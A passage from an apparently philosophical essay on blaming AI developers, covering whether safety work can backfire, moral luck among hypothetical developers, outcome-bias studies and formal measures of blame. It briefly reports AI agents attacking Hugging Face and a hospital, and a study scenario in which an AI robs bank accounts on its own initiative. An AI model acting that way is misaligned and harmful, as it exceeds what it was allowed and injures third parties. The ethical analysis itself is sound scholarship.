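The logarithm makes contributions easy to add. If ten projects each independently doubled the odds, together they would raise a 1% chance of survival to about 91%, although any one alone would have looked nearly worthless. This suits Yudkowsky's aim of encouraging people who saw little hope. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, an online reply, accepts the goal of maximising the log-odds but objects that the mindset he attached to it, "dying with dignity", is demotivating.

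Bits are a poor measure of how much harm a project prevents. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, whether the chance goes from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%. Yet the first improvement counts for almost eighteen times as many bits. One bit raises the chance more in the middle of the range, where it takes 50% to about 67%. Yudkowsky took this into account in his own work and wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%.

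The score is useful as a measure of effort because a developer can earn it and still fail. Birch gets credit for whatever its precautions could reasonably have been expected to achieve, and a token test earns almost nothing however much it cost. But the score depends on probabilities that nobody can measure directly. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point earns 1.01 bits from an assessor who starts at 1% and 0.17 from one who starts at 90%, so a developer can raise its score by being more pessimistic about what would happen without it. It can also overestimate its own plan's chance of working. Yudkowsky warned that in a field this unforgiving, a plan that at first seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in practice.

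A company's score also has to include everything else it does. If its safety team adds one bit while its other teams subtract two by building more dangerous systems, the company has made survival less likely. The company could then deserve blame even if its safety team deserves praise.

### Could safety work make things worse?

So far it has seemed safe to assume that alignment work itself never earns a negative score. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, challenge this with the story of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk. Chalk will improve her grip and let her climb higher, but it will not prevent the fall. The bystander should refuse, because it is better for her to break a few bones now than to die later. The three philosophers argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. They offer this as a puzzle, and invite anyone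 who dislikes the conclusion to find the false premise among these four:

- *Certain Failure*: AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- *Getting Worse*: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
- *Comparison*: with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
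- *Common Decency*: nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

Sterilising surgical instruments escapes the argument, because clean scalpels do not grow more dangerous over time.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that making disasters rarer isn't enough, since it only gives AI longer to grow more powerful before the next one. Suppose that without safety measures a weak system is sure to kill 10,000 people, and that with them a much stronger one might kill a million. If the early failure would prevent the later one, the measures reduce expected deaths only if they bring the chance of the later failure below 1%. The authors doubt that safety can improve so fast, because it depends on fallible people and devices and requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without being precise. Using AI to improve safety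 would not guarantee success either, because it could be disastrous if the power to harm exceeded the power to protect even briefly.

People who favour mitigation expect alignment to fail and want to limit the damage, like putting mats under a climber who will fall. Critics reply that mitigation faces the same obstacles and may also make the date of failure less predictable, which can raise the expected damage. If damage grows with the square of the time before failure, a failure in year five does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year two or year eight does 34 on average. The critics concede that some measures could serve both purposes. Handles bolted to the rock would help the climber go up and give her something to grab as she fell, so a fall from higher up might hurt her less. Monitoring that lets staff shut down a misbehaving agent seems more like a handle than like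 chalk, which only helps with climbing.

The paper groups the remaining replies under "holism", the view that one should consider the whole course of events, not just the first failure. People might learn from failures, or AI's benefits might outweigh them. In the most telling example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack much bigger. The paper presents holism as a challenge to Comparison, but this example leaves Comparison intact and undermines Getting Worse, because the overall result is better even though the first disaster is worse. The paper answers that nobody can be so sure of the later disasters with AI, and that a good safety record might attract funding and bring the final catastrophe forward.

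The village example matters because the case for withholding safety measures (refusing chalk) is strongest if an early disaster would stop AI development. OpenAI began training a more powerful model the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which is some evidence that it wouldn't. But that attack killed nobody, and a disaster on the scale envisioned in the paper might stop the industry. If it didn't, withholding safety measures would add an early disaster without preventing the later one.

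A more modest version of the worry applies even if failure isn't certain. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which alignment work makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a release would be worth $50 million to the developer and $50 million to its customers, while a failure would cost the developer $100 million and other people $900 million. At a 60% chance of failure, the developer's expected loss is $60 million, which is more than it would gain, so it does not release the system. Alignment work then cuts the chance of failure to 20%. The developer's expected loss falls to $20 million, so it releases the system, and society gets $100 million of benefits but $200 million of expected damage.

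In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks alignment work can backfire even if the aligned system never fails, because the work speeds progress towards dangerous capabilities and other people can reuse its techniques to build systems without the same restrictions. Guest and colleagues are more hopeful, and think measures such as giving regulators the power to block risky releases could keep alignment work very beneficial overall.

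Sincere effort can do harm, but whether the people involved are to blame depends on what they had reason to expect. A researcher with good grounds for thinking that her work reduces the risk is not to blame if it turns out to be useless. But a manager who funds the same work knowing that it will mainly be used to justify a reckless release is to blame, however good the research. People who never ask what their results will be used for, though they could easily find out, fall somewhere in between.

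Even if all four premises were true, they would not give a developer a reason to build AI without safeguards. The bystander can only give the climber chalk or refuse it, but the developer is in the climber's position and can stop. At most, failure is certain only if the developer continues. A company that left out safeguards so that its system would fail early would knowingly expose thousands of people to a disaster it could have avoided by stopping.

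## Whether a bad outcome adds to the blame

Cedar and Dogwood, the two careless companies, skipped the same tests, but only Dogwood's system hurt anyone. Most people would be angrier with Dogwood, even though it was only by chance that its training left a dangerous flaw in its system and Cedar's didn't.

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in 1976 and expected it to sound like a contradiction. Luck can make people richer or healthier, but many people think it can't make anyone morally better or worse. If they are right, Dogwood's managers are no worse than Cedar's.

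### The control principle

The puzzle rests on an assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the control principle: we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors within their control. It follows that two people deserve the same assessment if they differ only in things they could not control. Many everyday reactions fit this principle. We stop blaming a woman for stepping on our toes when we learn that somebody pushed her. If two drivers take every precaution and a dog runs in front of one of them, we don't judge that driver more harshly than the other.

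Other reactions conflict with it. We blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose target tripped just as the bullet arrived. Nagel, in *Moral Luck* (1979), describes a truck driver who runs over a child. If he drove faultlessly, he will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself. If he had neglected to have his brakes checked and this contributed to the child's death, he will blame himself for the death, although he would have blamed himself only slightly for the neglect if no child had run into the road.

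Williams also discussed a driver, but a blameless one. He thought such a driver would and should feel what he called agent-regret, which a bystander wouldn't feel. His best-known case is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice, so the painter cannot know when he leaves whether it is justified. If he turns out to lack talent, the choice was a mistake, but if an injury on the voyage stops him from painting, he will never find out whether it was.

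Like the painter, AI developers stake a great deal on an ability they may not have. A company that expects to learn how to align superintelligence in time would be proved wrong if its methods failed, but not if an earthquake destroyed its data centres. The comparison doesn't help the company much, because Williams accepted that the painter's family could still have a grievance after he succeeded. A developer that risks strangers' lives is also more like a trustee than like the painter. Williams wrote that a trustee may not gamble with children's money, even if the children would keep all the winnings, and that winning does not remove the objection.

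Birch, the careful company whose system hurt patients, is like Nagel's faultless driver, and Dogwood is like his driver with bad brakes. Bad luck can make an existing fault worse without creating a new one, so even someone who believes in moral luck can reject the simple outcome standard, under which Birch is to blame.

Nagel suggests that blame for negligence seems to be the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. This works for Birch, whose fault is zero. Taken literally, though, it would also clear Cedar, whose carelessness caused no harm. Yet Nagel himself thinks the lucky driver has something to reproach himself for. A better formula would start with the blame that the carelessness deserves by itself and add more for any harm it causes.

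Nagel also points out that people can tell in advance how the verdict will depend on the result. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while racing up the stairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. A manager at Cedar could have had the same thought on launch day, when there was still time to run the tests. Nagel adds that some actions are so risky that no result could make them acceptable. Someone who believes in moral luck can therefore condemn a reckless developer even if it succeeds.

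He did not think the conflict had a satisfactory solution. Luck affects people's circumstances and characters as well as their results, so applying the control principle consistently would leave almost nothing to blame people for. In one of his examples, an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. AI developers are subject to luck in their circumstances too. A start-up that cannot afford to train a frontier model never has to decide whether to release one, so its founders may avoid blame because they lack money.

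### Is Dogwood worse than Cedar?

Some philosophers think results can make someone more blameworthy. Michael Moore points out that we resent people who cause harm more than those who merely risk it, and that we feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more to blame.

Michael Otsuka offers a principle that explains why luck should count against Dogwood but not Birch. He thinks people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame altogether. A careful driver who hits a dog is just unlucky. A reckless driver has taken a gamble he could have refused, and he is more to blame if he hits a dog than if he gets home safely. On this view, Dogwood is more to blame than Cedar, but Cedar is still to blame for gambling.

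Under Otsuka's principle, Birch may still be to blame for the injuries, because it could have declined to release its system. If releasing it was like driving carefully, the injuries were bad luck and Birch is not to blame for them. If the remaining risk was too large to impose on hospitals and patients, Birch was also gambling, even though its careful testing had made injuries less likely.

Michael Zimmerman thinks results change what an agent is to blame *for*, but not how blameworthy it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a distinction between the scope of responsibility and its degree. Cedar is to blame for skipping tests and exposing people to danger. Dogwood is to blame for the same things and for the injuries, so it is responsible for more, but the two companies are equally blameworthy. This view explains why Dogwood has more to answer for, and it keeps the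 control principle as a rule about degree.

Matt Talbert supports this separation with a puzzle about two assassins who shoot a victim at the same time. In one version either shot would have killed him, and in the other both were needed. Theories of causation differ on whether each assassin contributed more to the death in the first version or the second. Talbert finds it implausible that we must choose among these theories before we can tell how blameworthy the assassins are. Similarly, we can judge how careless Dogwood was without settling whether its model or the hospital's outdated software contributed more to the damage.

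David Enoch compares moral judgement with judging a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can assess her choice by the odds she faced, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch thinks we have reason to assess people morally in the same way, because how well someone chose predicts what they will do next better than how things turned out. This matters for AI developers because they go on to train more powerful models. If Cedar treats its next model as it treated this one, the good result this time will not protect anybody.

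Zimmerman applies his principle to circumstances as well. In his example, George kills a man who insulted him. Georg would also have killed a man who insulted him, but Georg is deaf and never heard the insult. Zimmerman says that Georg is as blameworthy as George, although there is nothing Georg is to blame for. By the same reasoning, the founders of the start-up would be as blameworthy as Cedar's managers if they would have skipped the tests when they had the money to train a frontier model. Few people would accept this conclusion, and nobody could check what the founders would have done.

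Critics such as Moore and Robert Hartman say that anyone who accepts that luck in circumstances can affect blame has no principled reason to deny that luck in results can too. Hartman imagines three people who each set out to shoot someone. One sneezes before she can pull the trigger, another fires but hits a passing bird, and the third kills her target. He thinks the one who sneezed is less blameworthy than the one who hit the bird, though only luck separates them, and concludes that the one who hit the bird is likewise less blameworthy than the one who killed her target.

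One reply is that the would-be killer who sneezed is just as bad as the one who hit the bird. Eduardo Rivera-López replies instead that we have to accept some luck in circumstances to hold anyone responsible for anything, but we can hold people responsible without letting results affect how blameworthy they are. Cedar's managers made a decision that the start-up's founders never made, which gives us something definite to blame the managers for, even though it was partly luck that they had the decision to make.

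A third position confines blame to what the agent intended or chose. Adam Smith wrote that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to "the intention or affection of the heart", though he admitted that people's actual feelings do not follow this rule. On this view, Dogwood is to blame for its carelessness but not, strictly, for the injuries. It should still regret the injuries and make amends for them. Susan Wolf describes a virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even when one is not responsible for them. She compares it to generosity because it means giving more than justice requires.

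Wolf's idea is most useful for Birch. If Birch truthfully announced that its testing had been impeccable but did nothing for the hospital, it would be missing something. It should help to restore the computers, look after the patients, and tell other developers about the flaw. Dogwood should do all this too, but it also deserves blame. Darren Domsky objects that Wolf leaves out part of our reaction to careless people. If the driver with bad brakes kills a child, we want him to feel worse, and we also judge him more blameworthy.

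Cedar caused no injury for its managers to regret or repair. But Williams noticed that people who reason badly and succeed by luck can be glad of the result and still alarmed at how they reached it. Cedar's managers ought to feel some of that alarm, run the tests they skipped, and change how they approve releases. If they conclude that the tests were unnecessary, they commit a further fault.

Cedar is to blame on all three views, so on none of them is a good result a defence for careless work. The views differ over Dogwood, where Zimmerman's distinction seems the most satisfactory. Under it, the patients can blame Dogwood for their injuries, which is difficult if blame depends only on intentions, and Cedar's managers are no better just because their training run went well. Moore's case for going further rests on the strength of people's reactions to harm, but those reactions may have another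 source.

### A bad result as evidence of carelessness

Outsiders rarely see how careful a company was, but they hear about its disasters. According to what philosophers call the epistemic argument, this is why we blame people more when they cause harm. A bad outcome is evidence of a fault, and we may mistake stronger evidence of a fault for a worse one.

For example, suppose half of all developers are careless. Their systems cause a serious failure 20% of the time, and careful developers' systems do so 5% of the time. Among 200 developers, the average results would be as follows.

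| | Serious failure | No serious failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Careful | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Before seeing the results, an outsider should estimate a 50% chance that any given developer is careless. Of the 25 developers whose systems failed, 20 were careless, so a failure should raise the estimate to 80%. Of the 175 whose systems did not fail, 80 were careless, so a success should lower it only to about 46%.

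It is therefore reasonable to suspect Dogwood after its system attacks a hospital, but not to trust Cedar much more than before. Success is weak evidence of care because most careless developers also succeed. A failure multiplies the odds that a developer is careless by four, while a success multiplies them by about 0.84. If releases were independent trials, about eight successes would cancel out one failure. But releases are not independent, and new models can do things that old ones could not, so eight harmless chatbots are poor evidence that a developer is being careful with a ninth system that can hack into computers.

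A developer may also seem to have succeeded only because nobody has looked closely. Anthropic and Meta, for example, seemed to have succeeded until OpenAI's hacking incident became public.

How strongly a failure suggests carelessness also depends on how much difference care makes. Suppose alignment were so hard that careless developers failed 95% of the time and careful ones 90%. A failure would then only raise the chance that a developer was careless from 50% to 51%. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could align a superintelligence with present methods, a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the company responsible had taken less care than its rivals.

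The evidential reading justifies suspicion, but it doesn't make Dogwood more blameworthy than Cedar. Once investigators have read both companies' records and found that both skipped the same tests for the same reasons, the outcomes should not change their opinion of how careful either company was. Someone who still blames Dogwood more either thinks that outcomes matter in themselves or still treats the bad outcome as evidence of carelessness.

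Birch suffers most from this kind of reasoning. An outsider who knows only that Birch's system failed should think there is an 80% chance that Birch was careless, although it wasn't. Birch can correct the mistake only if it kept good records of its testing and lets other people read them.

### How people assign blame in experiments

In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), undergraduates in five studies read about medical decisions or gambles and how each had turned out. They rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision-maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had, so the result should not have changed their ratings, but they gave better ratings when things had turned out well.

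In one of the decisions, a man chose an 80% chance of winning $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to +30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if they read that he had won and −6.5 if they read that he got nothing. The gamble was worth $240 on average in both cases.

The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, each of whom rated 15 versions of medical decisions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it online with 692 people, showing different outcomes to different groups so that no participant could compare them, and found the same bias.

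A bad decision is not always a blameworthy one, so these results do not directly concern moral judgement. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) examined a moral case. Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a company, or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season concentrates the fertiliser and many people fall seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes it and nobody is hurt. Each of the 513 participants included in the analysis read one of the twelve versions.

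The harm made little difference to how wrong people thought the action was. Stuart and Kneer measured each factor's influence with partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.189 for Jarvis's knowledge and 0.018 for the harm. Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot had no significant overall effect. So, at least in this story, people held a company to much the same standard of wrongness as a person.

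They might still have blamed Jarvis more when people fell ill. Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiments had a similar design but also varied what the agent wanted. Cushman found that people judge wrongness mainly by the agent's state of mind, while blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused harm. So a person could think that Cedar and Dogwood acted equally wrongly and still want to punish only Dogwood.

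Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) tested whether people would still blame an agent more for a worse outcome if they noticed they were doing so. Some participants read two stories side by side that differed only in outcome, and tended to find both agents equally blameworthy. Others read only one story, and those who read the more harmful version blamed the agent more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly all of this difference arose because people who read about the worse outcome thought the agent had been more negligent.

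This is close to what the epistemic argument predicts. If one person read a news report about Dogwood and another read one about Cedar, the first would probably see more negligence, but someone who saw both companies' test records together would probably blame them equally. It also suggests that the public will tend to think Birch was negligent, though it wasn't.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, looked at how people divide blame among an AI system, its user and its developer. Participants in Britain and the United States read that an AI had broken into hundreds of bank accounts, and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The ratings did not have to add up to 100. In one study, 159 people read one of two versions:

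- The developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways of attacking banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. A malicious user then told the AI to rob a bank.
- The developer had not done enough testing to discover the danger. A user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and went grocery shopping, and the AI chose to rob a bank.

| Blame, 0 to 100 | Developer ignored the test results | Developer tested too little |
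|---|---|---|
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |

The difference between the two developers was not statistically significant. Yet participants rated the harm as much more foreseeable for the developer who had seen the test results (80.8) than for the other (61.7). They did not seem to treat failing to look for a danger as a lesser fault than finding it and carrying on, although the law usually does. A company that avoids testing so that it can plead ignorance is therefore unlikely to get much sympathy.

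The comparison is flawed because only one version had a malicious user, who may have drawn some of the blame away from the developer. The study also cannot show whether outcomes affect blame, because both versions end in the same robbery. Finding out what people think of Cedar would require a third version, in which the developer skips the tests and no robbery follows.

The same paper also compares its results with an earlier study that did not mention the developer. In that study, people who read about the vague request rated the AI's blame at 73.8 and the user's at 49.7. When the story included a negligent developer, the user's rating fell to 36.4, even though the new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating did not change significantly. So people blamed the AI heavily, but they also blamed the company that made it.

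Participants also judged people more harshly than AI systems for doing the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI made the vague request and a man decided to rob the bank, participants rated the man's blame at 93.9, about 20 points higher than the AI's blame when it made the same decision.

### From what people think to what developers deserve

None of these surveys can settle whether Dogwood deserves more blame than Cedar. Stuart and Kneer accept that people may blame robots even if robots are not proper objects of blame. People may also blame a company too much or too little, even when most of them agree.

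But experiments can weaken an argument based on what people think. Moore notes that we resent people more when they cause harm, and infers that results affect blameworthiness. If we resent them more because we assume they were more careless, our resentment is evidence only that carelessness matters, which nobody denies. Moore would need cases in which people know that two agents were equally careless and still put more blame on the one who caused harm. When Kneer and Machery presented such cases side by side, most of the difference in blame disappeared.

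Moore's defenders can reply that people who see two nearly identical stories may guess that the researcher is testing their consistency, and give equal ratings for that reason. They can also reply that participants may first get angry about the harm and then call the agent negligent to justify their anger. If so, results influence blame directly. Even then, participants would be giving carelessness as their reason, which suggests that they do not think the harm alone justifies more blame.

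The experiments are more useful as a guide to judging real companies. Investigators could have one group assess a developer's precautions before learning what its system did. They could also compare its records with those of a developer that has had no accident, and ask whether they would have criticised that developer for the same omissions. Either method would help Birch, whose care is easy to overlook after a disaster, and would expose Cedar, which has had no accident to prompt anyone to check its records.

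## Judging developers who could not know whether alignment would work

Investigators who judge a developer's precautions without considering the result still need a standard. Birch released its system after every available test found nothing wrong. The hospital's patients would have been better off if Birch had not released it, but nobody at Birch could have known that. Whether Birch acted as it ought to have depends on what "ought" means.

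### Three meanings of "ought"

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. In *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, Mason (2013) adds that B is in fact the cure.

*Objectively*, Jill ought to prescribe B, because it would have the best result. *Prospectively*, she ought to prescribe A, because it is the most reasonable choice given her evidence. *Subjectively*, she ought to do whatever she believes is right, so if a dream has convinced her that C is the cure, she ought to prescribe C.

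Jackson thought Jill clearly should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. Fred Feldman, discussing a case with the same structure, insisted that the right thing to do is whatever would actually be best. Mason thinks the example alone cannot settle the matter, because people use all three senses of "right" for different purposes. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can say that B would have been right, and treat her next patient better. John can say that she was right to give him A, the safe drug, because he wants a doctor who handles uncertainty sensibly. People use the subjective sense to judge someone's conscience. Mason's example is a man brainwashed by years in the army who orders a court martial because he really thinks it is his duty.

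A developer faces Jill's problem if it can either sell a modest system that it understands or build one of two much more powerful systems without knowing which one it could control. Choosing a powerful system at random would be like prescribing B. The developer would deserve blame for taking that gamble even if it succeeded and the choice turned out to be objectively best.

Blame therefore shouldn't follow the objective sense. Feldman could agree, because calling an act wrong does not settle whether the person who did it deserves blame. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999) gives the example of a kleptomaniac who takes a candy bar. She clearly acts wrongly, but that leaves open whether she is culpable.

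Blame also shouldn't depend only on a developer's own beliefs, since Dogwood's managers may have sincerely thought that the tests they skipped were a waste of time. The prospective sense fits best, as long as it covers what the developer should have found out as well as what it knew. Mason sets the standard at what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances, and thinks perfect rationality would be too much to ask.

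A developer's beliefs can count against it even when they fall short of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case of Rosen's in which a man called Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so he had no good reason to think it was arsenic. He believed it was arsenic but did not know it, and he is as much to blame as if he had known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers tend to discuss blame in terms of belief instead of knowledge, partly because of arguments like this one. Similarly, a manager who releases a model believing that it will probably hurt people cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't know it would.

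Developers often expect something to go wrong but cannot say what. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas hold that people are to blame for a result only if they believed that something of exactly that kind could happen. John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only a more general belief, such as that somebody might get hurt. On Zimmerman and Vargas's view, Dogwood's managers could escape blame for the attack on the hospital if they had worried only about attacks on banks. That seems too generous, because the tests that would have protected banks would also have protected the hospital. Courts face a similar question when they ask whether a harm was foreseeable.

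### A formula for degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to calculate how blameworthy an action is for a bad outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the action *a* and some alternative *a′*. The calculation starts with how much less likely the outcome would have been under the alternative:

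δ = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *a′*))

If the alternative would have been just as dangerous or more so, δ is zero.

The next step takes account of cost. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob sacrificed himself, so δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore multiply δ by a factor that shrinks as the alternative becomes more expensive:

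degree of blame relative to *a′* = δ × [N − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)] ÷ N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is a number larger than the cost of the most expensive option. A larger N makes cost count less as an excuse. The final step is to repeat the calculation for every alternative and take the highest result.

Suppose a developer believes that releasing its system now carries a 10% risk of disaster, and that another year of safety work would reduce this to 4%, a difference of 0.06. If the delay would cost $2 billion and N is $10 billion, the developer's blame is 80% of that difference, or 0.048. The developer could also abandon the system, which would remove the risk but cost $8 billion.

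| Alternative to releasing now | Remaining risk | Drop in risk (δ) | Extra cost | Cost factor | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year's further safety work | 4% | 0.06 | $2 billion | 0.8 | 0.048 |
| Abandoning the system | 0% | 0.10 | $8 billion | 0.2 | 0.020 |

The developer's degree of blame is the higher figure, 0.048, which comes from its failure to delay. If N were $100 billion, the figures would be 0.059 for failing to delay and 0.092 for failing to abandon the system, making the developer almost twice as blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. They also let whoever builds the model decide, in part, what counts as a cost, so a developer might try to include the benefits its customers would miss during a year's delay.

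The formula measures how much the developer could have changed the chance of the outcome, not how bad the outcome would be, so 0.048 may seem small for a decision that could kill people. The same numbers would give the same result for a crashed website and for human extinction, unless someone chose a larger N for extinction. The result also doesn't depend on whether the disaster happens, so Cedar and Dogwood would score the same.

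Now suppose the developer believes that the extra year would be useless. It puts the risk at 10% whether it releases the system now or later, so δ is zero, and so is its blame for not delaying, however little it would have lost by delaying.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate this problem. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone. A doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warning may prescribe it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies from it. In both cases, they say, we should set aside the probabilities the person actually had. For the doctor, we should use the ones she would have had if she had read the literature. Likewise, if published research showed that a year's work would probably reduce the risk to 4%, the developer's blame goes back up to 0.048 even if nobody there had read it.

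Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes a rival definition. It is about responsibility for an outcome, which he considers weaker than blame but necessary for it. An agent who had control over an action is responsible for an outcome if the action caused it and the agent believed that one of the following was true of some alternative:

- it would have made the outcome less likely
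- it would have left the outcome equally likely, but made the agent less likely to be the one who caused it

Beckers adds the second possibility because of cases like a firing squad. Each of ten highly trained shooters is sure that the prisoner will die anyway, so none believes that holding fire would make the prisoner's death less likely. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, nobody would be to blame, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Under his own definition, each shooter whose bullet helps kill the prisoner is responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death. This matters for developers who say a rival would have built the same system anyway.

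Beckers's definition also clears the developer who thinks delay is useless. If the only choice is between releasing now and releasing in a year, this developer expects the same risk of disaster and the same chance of causing it either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let us substitute the probabilities an agent should have had, but Beckers's formal condition uses the agent's own.

If the developer could also have abandoned the system, Beckers would hold it responsible for any disaster the system caused. He measures the degree of responsibility by comparing the developer's choice with the safest available option. He takes the amount by which that option would have lowered the probability of the disaster, and adds the amount by which it would have lowered the probability of causing the disaster, multiplied by a weight, α. If both drops are 0.10 and α is 0.5, the developer scores 0.10 + 0.5 ×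 0.10 = 0.15. Cost doesn't affect the score, because Beckers leaves it for a later judgement about blame. If no disaster happened, the developer would score zero but might still be to blame for acting as it did.

### When not knowing is itself a fault

A developer that believes delay is useless may have had no research to read, but it may still be to blame if it could have done the research itself. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance.

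The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who works at a fitness centre. He presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. He didn't know what the button did, which would normally excuse him. But suppose he had thrown away the instruction booklet without reading it. Holly Smith (1983) calls such an earlier lapse a "benighting act", because it leaves the person ignorant of what they are doing when they later act. Gideon Rosen describes the duty John neglected as procedural, since people can't simply decide what to believe but can take steps such as reading the booklet or asking a colleague. On this account, John is to blame for the accident only because he is to blame for his ignorance.

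A developer commits a benighting act if it cancels a study that would have shown whether further safety work was worthwhile. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula applies to that earlier decision too. Suppose the developer should have expected an even chance that the study would show the extra year to be useful. It would have delayed and reduced the risk to 4% if the study showed this, and released the system at a risk of 10% if it didn't. The average risk with the study is therefore 7%, compared with 10% without it, so cancelling the study scores 0.03 before any discount for cost, even though the later decision to release scored zero.

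But if the developer was already sure that the study would find nothing, cancelling it also scores zero by the developer's own estimates, and we have to ask how the developer came to be so sure.

Zimmerman turns this into an argument against much ordinary blame. He thinks people are to blame for a benighting act only if they knew at the time that it was wrong. If they didn't, we have to look for a still earlier lapse that explains their ignorance, and so on, until we find an act they knew was wrong. Such acts may be rare, and if so, most people who do wrong through ignorance aren't to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Neil Levy goes further and thinks that even people who act against their own better judgement aren't blameworthy.

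Zimmerman's argument would not excuse Cedar or Dogwood, because employees objected when managers skipped the tests. Managers who understood the objections and overruled them for convenience would have known they were doing wrong. The argument might excuse a company that had hired only people who agreed with its managers. Wieland's *Ethics of ignorance* (2020) describes a rival view, attributionism, which holds that people are culpable for their ignorance whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern, whether or not they realised that they should have found out more. On this view, that company could still be to blame.

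Attributionism is also better at dealing with self-serving beliefs. A developer has a strong motive to believe that delay is useless, because then it can release its product now with a clear conscience. The mathematician Gowers (2026) admits to a similar temptation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. He writes that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about whether AI could kill everyone, in case he discovered moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He had likewise never read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, after being told that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian. Gowers has since started reading about AI risk. But if he could avoid the subject for that reason without running an AI company, so could developers, who stand to lose much more by facing it.

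Gowers knew why he was avoiding the subject, so even Zimmerman could criticise him. Zimmerman would find it harder to blame a manager who never notices that her optimism is convenient. Critics object that if blame requires conscious awareness of wrongdoing, people can escape blame by not thinking about what they are doing.

A company's standards of evidence are easier to observe than its motives. If it accepts one internal memo as proof that delay is pointless, but wants three independent studies before it will postpone a launch, its belief is probably self-serving. The belief could still be true, since experiments on today's models may reveal little about much more capable ones, in which case an extra year could achieve very little. But the company would have to show that it had looked into this and had acted consistently with the belief. Anthropic, for instance, could hardly say that delay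 is useless after postponing its next training run to work on alignment.

### When the experts disagree

A developer could investigate honestly and find that the experts disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Before the event, which was held at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, though people who attend such events are hardly typical.

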